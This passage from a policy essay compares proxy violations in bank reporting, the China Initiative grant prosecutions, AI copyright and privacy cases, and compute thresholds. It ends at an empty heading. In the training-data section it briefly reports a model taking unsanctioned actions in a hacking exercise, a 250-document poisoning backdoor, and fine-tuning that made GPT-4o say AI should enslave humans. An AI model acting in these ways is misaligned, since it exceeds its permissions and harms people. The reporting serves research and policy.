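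The reports now include all 100 launderers, but they no longer help investigators choose which transfers to examine. If investigators had time to examine 1,000 reports properly, they would find about 83 launderers under the smaller fine and 10 under the larger one. In Takáts's model, raising the fine first increases prosecutions and then reduces them to what they would be with no reports, even though the banks have paid for all the checking and filing.

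A fine can also be too small. If the checks cost $20 per transfer, the bank will skip them and risk the penalty unless the fine is at least about $34,000. The government therefore has to choose a fine within a range that can shift. If investigators discover 20% of unreported laundering instead of 10%, the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything falls by half, to $446,000. Takáts concludes that when laundering becomes more harmful and the government investigates it harder, fines on banks should fall. The United States instead raised them after the attacks of September 2001.

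Takáts suggests smaller fines, temporary protection from fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee makes the bank consider the work a weak report creates for the people who have to read it.

### Whether the reports lost their value

American figures up to 2004 fit the theory fairly well. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering fell after peaking in 1999. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, complained in 2005 that institutions were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". In one publicised case, a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

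These figures don't prove that the additional reports caused the fall in prosecutions. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001, and a report can help an investigation that ends in a different charge. The bureau also began imposing its own fines only in 2002, three years after the peak, although other fines had been rising since the 1990s. The number of reports from all institutions has continued to grow, from fewer than 700,000 in 2004 to about 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023.

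Evidence from Europe is mixed. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that reports increased while the quality of the information fell in most countries, but not in the Netherlands. In Italy, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after on-site inspections, using uninspected banks as a reference. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspectors can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for one missed launderer mainly gives the bank a reason to avoid missing another.

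### Incident reports from AI developers

An AI regulator would repeat OSHA's mistake if it inspected only the developers that reported many incidents. A developer could avoid inspection by deciding, as Caterpillar's doctor did, that a whole class of events did not qualify. OSHA's remedies would work here too. The regulator could inspect some developers at random and compare their incident logs with records that staff keep for other purposes, such as security tickets. OSHA's experience suggests that this would take far more time than checking whether a log exists.

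Heavy fines for failing to report incidents would push AI developers to over-report, like the banks, if the law defined incidents loosely. Suppose a developer's automatic monitor checks 10 million sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. It would raise 1,000 false alarms a day, and a compliance department worried about fines might forward them all. New York's reporting rule, like California's, mostly avoids this by concentrating on incidents that have already caused serious harm, but it gives the state fewer early warnings. A broader rule could require developers to rank each report by seriousness and explain the ranking. Banks in Takáts's model cannot do this, because he assumes that a short report cannot convey how suspicious a transaction looked. A regulator dealing with a handful of frontier developers could also read longer reports and question the engineers.

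Takáts's advice to reduce fines suits AI less well. The banks in the model report honestly on other people, whereas an AI developer reports on itself and may face lawsuits over what it discloses. A small fine for silence leaves the developer with a good reason to stay silent, while a large one can lead it to file hundreds of trivial reports and describe the one serious incident in the same bland language. A penalty for misleading descriptions would discourage this if the regulator checked them as closely as the Coast Guard checks a suspicious oil record book.

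## The China Initiative and the prosecution of undisclosed research ties

Scientists who apply for American government grants must disclose their other jobs, funding and foreign affiliations, so that the agency can tell whether somebody else is already paying for the same work or has a claim on their time. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat espionage and technology theft benefiting the Chinese government. Its prosecutors soon charged professors with fraud or false statements over omissions from these disclosures.

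The department had good reason to look for charges that were easier to prove than economic espionage. For an espionage conviction, prosecutors have to show that the information was a trade secret, that the defendant knowingly took it, and that the defendant knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. University scientists publish most of what they discover, so there may be no trade secret to steal. An undisclosed job is easier to prove because it can leave behind a signed contract, a foreign bank account and a form that omits both.

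### From spies to grant forms

The Department of Justice (2020) said on its China Initiative web page that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of trade-secret theft cases had some link to China. It never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so outsiders had to make their own lists of cases.

Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) compiled the best public count of China Initiative cases for MIT Technology Review, in *The US Crackdown on Chinese Economic Espionage Is a Mess*. The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021) describes their method. They started with the Justice Department's press releases and compared them with the court documents for each case; the two did not always match. They then added programme cases that were missing from the department's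 website.

An analysis of the China Initiative found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. About a quarter of the cases (19) included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both spying for a foreign government and ordinary theft of trade secrets. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", mostly undisclosed ties to China. Research integrity cases made up 16 of the 31 cases prosecutors began in 2020. Of the 148 people charged, 130 (88%) were of Chinese heritage. By the end of 2021, about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, and a significant number of the research integrity cases had collapsed.

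The department disagreed about which cases belonged on the list. A spokesman gave a smaller tally of nine economic espionage prosecutions, seven trade-secret cases and 12 matters involving fraud against universities or grant-making agencies. The Department of Justice (2021) last updated its web page on November 19, 2021, two days after the reporters sent it questions. It removed 39 defendants from the page, including some whose prosecutions had failed.

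The low conviction rate also overstates the programme's failures, because many cases were still open and some defendants were hackers or officials in China, whom no American court could try. The programme did not mainly target academics, at least over its whole life. But in 2020 it largely pursued cases over grant forms, so its focus had clearly shifted away from espionage.

### Charles Lieber

The strongest grant case was against Charles Lieber, a former chair of Harvard's chemistry department. His research group had received more than $15 million in federal grants since 2008. In 2012 he signed a three-year contract with the Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government scheme to recruit leading scientists. According to the Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses*, the contract offered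 up to $50,000 a month in salary, up to $150,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory.

Joining the plan was legal, but lying to the government about it was a crime. The IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying about his affiliation* (2023) describes two false statements. In April 2018 Lieber told Defense Department investigators that nobody had asked him to take part. The following January he caused Harvard to tell the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, that he had never taken part. He had also failed to report his Wuhan income to the tax authorities or to disclose a Chinese bank account that he said held about $200,000.

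In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber on all six counts, four of them for tax and bank-reporting offences. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage or with passing on secrets, so the verdict established that he had lied but not whether China had gained anything it shouldn't have.

In April 2023 the judge sentenced Charles Lieber to the two days he had already spent in custody, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution. The government had asked for 90 days in prison. The fine and restitution totalled less than two months of the maximum salary in his contract with Wuhan University of Technology, although the case also ended his career at Harvard. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. If the government aimed to keep his expertise out of China, the prosecution failed and may have backfired.

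### Anming Hu and Gang Chen

Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, did research for NASA. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a post at the Beijing University of Technology. Choate's *Professor Accused of Hiding China Ties from NASA Acquitted of All Charges* explains that the case depended on a 2011 law that bars researchers from using NASA money to work with "China or a Chinese-owned company". FBI agents had first suspected Hu of spying and watched him for nearly two years without finding evidence. They arrested him in February 2020 on three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements.

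The jury deadlocked in June 2021 after three days of deliberation, VOA reported, and prosecutors announced that they would retry Hu. Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him that September instead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the judge's finding that the government had offered no evidence that Hu had ever worked with a Chinese university on NASA-funded research. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2021), the judge also reasoned that NASA had received the research it paid for, and that prosecutors could not prove Hu knew the restriction covered Chinese universities, because neither his contracts nor his university's guidance documents said so.

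In January 2021 agents arrested Gang Chen, an MIT mechanical engineer and naturalized American citizen born in China. Prosecutors accused him of omitting ties to Chinese institutions from grant applications. According to The Wire China, Chen and Lieber both faced the wider accusation of complicity in China's large-scale theft of American technology. A year later prosecutors dropped the case against Chen because, AAJA Voices reports, they did not have enough evidence. Press reports said officials at the Energy Department, which had funded him, had told prosecutors that he did not have to disclose the ties.

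By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had broken up. "I will never be the same Gang Chen again," he said in Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump’s Troubled ‘China Initiative’ After Failures, Criticism* (2022).

Prosecutors can easily prove that a form is incomplete only if the form makes clear what belongs on it. Lieber had given false answers to direct questions about a contract he had signed, which is similar to falsifying an oil record book. Hu and Chen had at most left out things that the rules did not clearly require. Prosecutors had to prove what each man understood and intended, which is close to the sort of question that proxy violations are supposed to avoid.

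### The ethnic imbalance

The legal scholar Andrew Kim studied earlier prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, using defendants' names to infer their ethnicity. In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* he found that 17% of defendants from 1997 to 2009 were of Chinese descent, compared with 52% afterwards. Kim later extended the work to cases brought up to 2020 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. According to MIT Technology Review, he found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged under the act and significantly less likely to be convicted.

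The first of these findings does not prove bias. If the Chinese government is behind much of the theft and prefers to recruit people who speak Chinese, fair enforcement would also produce a large share of Chinese defendants. The lower conviction rate is more troubling, because it suggests that prosecutors were charging Chinese defendants on weaker evidence. If they had demanded the same strength of evidence against everyone, conviction rates should have been about the same in each group, though defendants who stayed in China could account for some of the gap.

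Kim also found that just under half of all defendants were accused of stealing secrets for China's benefit. The department's figure of 80% is not directly comparable because it covers only economic espionage, while Kim's covers every prosecution under the act, including thefts by one company from another.

### Fear among scientists

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. In the whole sample, 42% were afraid of conducting research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Yet 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

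The survey almost certainly overstates the fear. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group formed in response to Chen's arrest, distributed it through its members and professional associations. Scientists who felt threatened were more likely to answer, and respondents knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both biases in their preprint. The most quoted result, that 72% did not feel safe as researchers, combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure. Hostility towards Asian Americans had also risen during the pandemic, and 65% gave anti-Asian hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe, almost as many as the 67% who named government investigations.

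Two other surveys recruited respondents differently but produced similar results. In a University of Michigan survey at five universities, 59% of respondents did not feel safe, and in a national survey by the University of Arizona, 51% of the Chinese scientists feared government surveillance. The response rates were only 32% and about 7%, so these surveys may have some of the same bias.

Among the 445 scientists who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. Scientists who stop applying for grants no longer have to fill in the forms, so the government learns less about their foreign ties than it did before.

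### Departures

Scientists who say they have thought about leaving may not leave, so Xie and colleagues also tracked departures. They searched a database of scientific papers for authors with Chinese surnames who had started their careers at American institutions and later published only from abroad. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain* reports that 19,955 of these scientists left between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621, and the brief reports a 75% increase after the programme began. In 2021, 67% of those who left went to mainland China or Hong Kong.

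But the number was already growing fast. The preprint's yearly figures for moves to China alone add up to 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. The total rose 49% in the three years before the programme could have had much effect and 40% in the three years after. The later rise was somewhat larger in number of people (428 compared with 347), which is why growth appears to speed up in the preprint's graphs. Counts and percentages also gave different answers in the dispute over traffic stops in Washington State.

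China was also spending heavily on science and offering returning researchers money and prestige. The fear respondents reported in the surveys suggests that the prosecutions probably caused some of the departures, but nobody can say how many without a comparison group, such as scientists from India.

### Research output after the NIH investigations

A study of scientists' publications has a stronger design, but it covers a different set of investigations. In August 2018 the director of the NIH asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 these investigations had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China. Most cases did not lead to criminal charges, but some scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

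*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 senior life scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. It used difference-in-differences, the method of the traffic-stop studies, to test whether the first group fell behind after 2018. Scientists in that group published about 2% fewer papers in the main medical database than they otherwise would have, and those papers received about 10% fewer citations. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2018, and the gap began to open in 2019, before the pandemic.

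The fall in citations could mean that the research was less important or that other scientists had become reluctant to cite it. The pandemic may have enlarged the later effect, because China restricted travel for longer than most countries. The study also cannot separate the effect of the NIH's letters from that of the China Initiative, which began three months later, or from that of worsening relations between the two countries. Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere. Losses were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, but they were linked even more strongly to how much a field collaborated with China. These patterns suggest that many scientists who were never investigated became more cautious.

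Interviews with 12 scientists support that explanation. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost closed their laboratory. Others could legally have continued their work with China but thought it too risky, because investigators might treat any reporting mistake as a sign of something worse. One effect did differ by ethnicity. Among scientists with Chinese collaborators, citations to NIH-funded papers fell by about 7% more for Asian scientists than for others, although total citations fell by nearly the same amount in both groups.

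In 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on politics in health research.

### The department's defence

Nobody seriously disputes that the Chinese government steals technology. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that known incidents of Chinese espionage "far outnumber those by any other country". The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) quotes then FBI director Christopher Wray as saying in January 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology. The Committee of 100 (2021) condemned the Justice Department's methods but still called the concern about espionage legitimate.

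Disclosure rules also help agencies avoid paying twice for the same research, which can happen when they don't know about a researcher's second employer, whether or not that employer is a foreign power. The evidence behind a suspicion of espionage is often classified, and a lesser charge lets prosecutors keep it secret, as in the terrorism cases after 2001. Some of the grant cases may therefore have been more serious than they looked, but outsiders cannot check this, and in Hu's case investigators had looked for espionage and found none.

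On February 23, 2022, Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the programme after a three-month review. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions. He conceded that grouping the cases under one name had encouraged a "harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for conduct related to China or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. He warned that the resulting loss of trust could harm national security by alienating the communities that the Chinese government targets.

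Olsen also assigned officials in Washington to supervise the department's grant cases. They would consider whether the scientist had acted with intent, whether the omission was material (important enough to affect the agency's decision), and whether the case was connected to national or economic security. They would also consider civil or administrative remedies. A scientist who voluntarily corrected an earlier omission would be less likely to face prosecution.

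The House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to re-create the programme under another name, but the Senate did not act on the bill. House appropriators tried again in 2025 through a spending bill.

Lawyers and activists believe that something similar has already returned without a name. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reported in June 2026 their claims that the Trump administration had increased its targeting of Chinese scientists. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended Chen, told a meeting of the Asian American Scholar Forum that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He added that most of the investigations had not led to formal charges (Samson, 2026, *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Without charges, outsiders will find it even harder to count the cases than in 2021.

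### Undisclosed ties as a sign of espionage

The main weakness of the strategy was that ties to China were ordinary. In the NIH study, 31% of the scientists had published with a colleague at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 80% of the scientists who answered the question said their university had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018, and only 3% said it still did. People who had built these ties with their employer's approval had little reason to think them suspicious, and some probably filled in the forms carelessly.

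Nobody has measured how often innocent scientists leave something out, but even at a low rate, most incomplete forms would come from innocent people. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 scientists with Chinese ties are stealing technology and that all 20 hide their ties. If 5% of the others also submit incomplete forms, investigators will find 519 incomplete forms, and only about 4% of them will belong to thieves. The record fines that fell mostly on safe AI firms had the same problem, but here the defendants were individuals who faced prison. A competent spy might also disclose a harmless-looking affiliation and hide only the theft.

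With so many possible defendants, the choice of whom to investigate mattered more than the rule itself, and enforcement fell overwhelmingly on people of Chinese heritage. The department denied choosing them for their heritage. But investigators looking for Chinese espionage will examine Chinese scientists' paperwork more closely than anyone else's, and they will find more mistakes there even if all scientists make mistakes equally often.

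Olsen's tests would have reduced both problems but would have made the cases harder to prove. If prosecutors had used the tests from the start, they would probably still have charged Lieber, but probably not Hu or Chen.

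## Training data: piracy and privacy cases against AI developers

Unlike the prosecutors in the grant cases, an author who sues an AI developer for copying a book does not have to prove what the defendant understood or intended, although bad intent increases the damages. Under American copyright law, anyone who copies a protected work without permission is liable unless they can justify it, for example as "fair use", an exception that allows some copying for purposes such as research and teaching.

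Copying also leaves good evidence. Developers train large language models on billions of words and often keep the files to train later models, so a pirated book may still be on a company's servers years later, under a file name that gives its title. Violations of European privacy law can be similarly easy to prove. A company must have a legal ground for using personal data before it starts, so a regulator can ask for the document that records this ground and check its date. Neither kind of case requires investigating how the finished model behaves.

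### Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for pirating their books and training models on them. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, one of the company's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. Anthropic then took at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021 and at least two million from another, PiLiMi, in July 2022. The two larger collections came with catalogues of titles and authors, and the company knew the books were pirated. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of obtaining books lawfully.

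The authors found it much harder to establish what Anthropic had done with the books. When they asked which copies it had used for what, the company answered that the question was too broad and that it could not count all its copying. It handed over a spreadsheet showing what had gone into various models, then took it back. The two sides were still arguing about the spreadsheet when the judge ruled, but the authors could prove the downloads without it.

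In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on Anthropic's training and its library. He found that training Claude on books was fair use, because the model learned from them to produce new writing and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, scanned them and discarded the originals. Alsup found this to be fair use too, because each scan replaced a copy the company had paid for. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, some of which it kept even after deciding never to train on them.

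Two days later another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case. He treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of the training, which he found to be fair use on the evidence before him. He also warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because large numbers of machine-written books could damage the market for human-written ones. The two judges disagreed about how the law applied to both the training and the downloading, although everyone accepted that the downloading had happened.

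Anthropic settled before a jury could set damages. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or about $72 billion for the 482,460 works in the settlement. The usual minimum of $750 per work would have come to about $362 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before legal fees and costs. The settlement covered far fewer works than the seven million downloads because many downloads were duplicates and only books registered with the Copyright Office in time were included.

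A judge approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. Copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April, and the court received only 350 valid opt-out requests, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals, and two law firms are contesting their exclusion from the lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. The administrators expected to send the first payments, about 70% of each award, in the week of November 23, 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. They will send the rest after Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund.

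The authors objected more to the training than to the downloads. The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, described the lawsuit as one of the first against an AI company for using unlicensed books to train language models. The authors lost on the training question but received money for the downloads, and in return they gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, including copying for training. They can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onwards. Veltman (2026) reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some of them thought the payment was small compared with the continuing threat from AI companies. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* pointed out that the case set no precedent for other developers.

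Newspaper readers could easily conclude that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion for training on books, although Judge Alsup had ruled that the training was lawful. Richman and Stuntz saw the same kind of confusion in pretextual charges. The confusion is milder here because Alsup had already explained publicly that the piracy was the unlawful act, and because the piracy did harm authors.

The settlement is probably a strong deterrent to piracy. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand, which suggests that each cost a few dollars or tens of dollars. A developer that can buy a book for $20 would be foolish to risk paying $3,100 for pirating it. Fear of liability seems to have had some effect even before the lawsuit, since Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books for legal reasons and began looking for another source in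 early 2024. Under the settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to change or withdraw any model trained on them.

### OpenAI and the Italian regulator

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation, and ten days later it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024) lists the conditions for lifting the restriction. OpenAI had to tell people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, that it trained models on their data, and give them a way to object. It also had to ask users their age. OpenAI reported by the end of April that it had met these conditions, and the Garante let the service return, according to IAPP's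 *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine. It imposed €9 million of this because OpenAI had not properly explained its use of data, had no system for checking ages, and could not show that it had chosen a legal ground for training before training began. The last violation depended almost entirely on dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but said in its defence that it and its lawyers had started work on the necessary assessment on January 11, 2023. The Garante could therefore find a violation without deciding whether OpenAI's eventual justification, a "legitimate interest" in developing its models, was good enough.

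The other €6 million had little to do with training. OpenAI had reported the March bug within the 72-hour limit, but to an authority that had no jurisdiction at the time. The Garante fined it €320,000 for this, although the bug could have affected only about 440 Italian users. It added €5.68 million because OpenAI had not carried out a public information campaign as ordered. The company had arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without first agreeing the content with the Garante. A regulator has good reason to punish disobedience, but these two penalties made up 40% of the fine, so anyone who saw only the total would overestimate what the Garante had found about the training.

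OpenAI never had to pay the fine. A Rome court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), suspended it in March 2025 in return for a financial guarantee and annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. The court annulled it only because the wrong regulator had made it, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, almost nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante had kept the violations it considered finished by then and sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case.

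*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that the early violations may now be beyond any regulator's reach, because the Irish authority's jurisdiction depends on a subsidiary that OpenAI did not have when it launched ChatGPT. On the court's reasoning, a foreign developer under investigation in a dozen European countries could set up a base in one of them shortly before the first fine and escape all the investigations. American prosecutors got round a similar problem with foreign ships by charging the false log that the crew brought into port, but the Garante had no such second offence to use.

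The 2023 restriction achieved more than the fine. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) describes the annulled decision as Europe's only final GDPR decision on the launch of generative AI, but credits the restriction with producing a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks. The article also describes how Ireland's authority persuaded Meta to delay training on public Facebook and Instagram posts for nearly a year and then proceed with better safeguards. A regulator that can keep a product off the market has more leverage than one that may collect a fine years later. However, ChatGPT's first age check relied on a date of birth that a 12-year-old could make up, and the Garante's conditions did not include testing whether the model would help someone do serious harm.

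### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, has sometimes made companies delete models they built from improperly obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo app had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. It was already on for most users, and the company used their photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the models and algorithms. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete any algorithms built from data its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

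A company that pays a fine keeps its model, so breaking the law is still profitable if the model earns more than the fine. A company that has to delete its model loses more the more valuable the model is. Deletion is also useful to the FTC because the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act.

Forcing a developer to delete a large language model may be a weak deterrent because it is so expensive. Engineers have no reliable way to remove one dataset's influence from a finished model, so the developer would have to retrain it from the start, even if only 1% of the training data was unlawful. Regulators and judges might hesitate to order this, and developers will not be deterred by a penalty they do not expect. If a model is worth $1 billion, a 0.5% chance of having to delete it costs the developer $5 million on average, while a 20% chance of a $50 million fine costs it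 $10 million. The regulator would also have to check that the developer had deleted every copy of the model and any smaller models trained on its output.

Deletion removes a dangerous model only if the developer trained it on unlawful data, and the developer can then train an equally dangerous replacement on lawful data. The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid addressed harm more directly, because it was based mainly on what the company's face recognition system had done to people in its shops. The FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches between customers and suspected shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the models.

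### Whether lawful data makes a model safer

Unpaid copying is itself a core harm in copyright law, as the misuse of personal data is in privacy law. Piracy becomes a proxy violation only if a regulator uses it to pressure developers whose models may be dangerous. Using it this way would make sense if developers with lawful data tended to build safer models.

One reason piracy and privacy cases might improve safety is that a developer with good records of its training data can find dangerous material in it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small open models. The models knew much less about the subject but were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted learning it later, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. Records can also help against sabotage. In 2025, researchers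 from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. A developer that knows where each document came from has a better chance of tracing such an attack.

But neither copyright nor privacy law classifies data by how dangerous it is. Downloading a pirated romance novel is illegal even though the book is no threat to public safety. A developer could delete every pirated book and still keep all its published virology papers, which may be lawful to train on and useful to a terrorist.

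Piracy was too common among frontier developers to be a useful sign of poor safety practices. A company that cuts corners on copyright may also cut them on safety testing, but there are too few frontier developers to measure this. Suppose 90% of unsafe developers and 80% of safe ones pirated books, and each one caught pays $1.5 billion. Even if all of them are caught, an unsafe developer's expected penalty is $1.35 billion and a safe developer's is $1.2 billion, a difference of only $150 million.

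Lawfully acquired training data does not guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic began buying books in 2024, yet its later model Mythos 5 took nearly all the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's hacking exercise. Nobody can tell from one company whether lawful data helps a little.

Much of a model's behaviour also comes from later stages of training, which may involve no pirated or personal data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 synthetic examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples probably infringed no copyright, but the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and in some of them it said that AI should enslave humans.

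### Buying, licensing and disclosing less

Anthropic's switch to printed books improved its legal position without changing much for the authors. The books it scanned included every title at issue in the lawsuit, so it could still train on the same works, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales. Anthropic had emailed major publishers about licences in 2024 but let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought it might have reached agreements if it had persisted.

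Other developers paid for licences, at prices that favour rich companies. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp at up to $250 million over five years. The publisher HarperCollins offered books to an AI company for $5,000 each for three years, with half going to the author. At that price, licensing all 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $2.4 billion, more than the settlement. A university laboratory or a start-up could not afford this, but having less money does not make its models more dangerous. If other courts follow Judge Alsup's ruling, small developers can buy and scan books instead, but even that cost Anthropic many millions of dollars.

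Litigation also gives developers a reason to say less about their data. In February 2023, Meta disclosed in its paper on the first LLaMA model that the training data included Books3. Authors used the disclosure when they sued Meta that July. In its paper on Llama 2, published later that month, Meta said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. Developers also have other reasons for secrecy. OpenAI listed the main sources for GPT-3 in 2020 but, citing competition and safety, gave almost no details for GPT-4 in March 2023, a few months before authors began suing it.

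Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. Developers scored poorly on data throughout, averaging about 20% on those questions in 2023. The researchers found persistent secrecy about the copyright status of data in 2024, and in 2025 they listed training data among the subjects companies were most opaque about.

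These scores do not show that litigation caused the secrecy. The average rose between 2023 and 2024, while lawsuits were multiplying, largely because companies gave the researchers previously unpublished information. The researchers then changed many of the questions and some of the companies for 2025, so a harder test may explain part of the fall. The LLaMA case is better evidence, but it concerns only one company.

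The EU AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which may make them more open. For safety purposes, a regulator could instead ask for confidential records of how a developer filtered out hazardous material. The regulator would learn more about the danger from those records than from a list of books, and the developer would have less reason to keep them vague because they would be of little use in a copyright lawsuit.

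## Reporting training compute as a stand-in for danger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It is more closely related to danger than pirated books are, because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable, and only a capable model can give much help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Several laws therefore use compute to decide which developers have duties to the government.

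Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, quote another paper's reasons for using training compute as a stand-in for danger: it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large training runs needed scarce chips and electricity, which governments could track, and that "scaling laws" roughly predicted the resulting model's capability.

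### Estimating a training run

A developer can estimate the compute before training starts. For most language models the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

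Suppose a model has 400 billion active parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under California's threshold of 10²⁶. The developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards its successes. If this adds 10% more compute, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

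Computing on this scale is hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the original run needs about 67 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $133 million. The chip supplier, the cloud company and the electricity company would all have records. But a training run looks much like a weather forecast from outside, as Koonin observed. The records could therefore prove how much computing a developer bought, but not that it all went into one model.

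### What the violation would be

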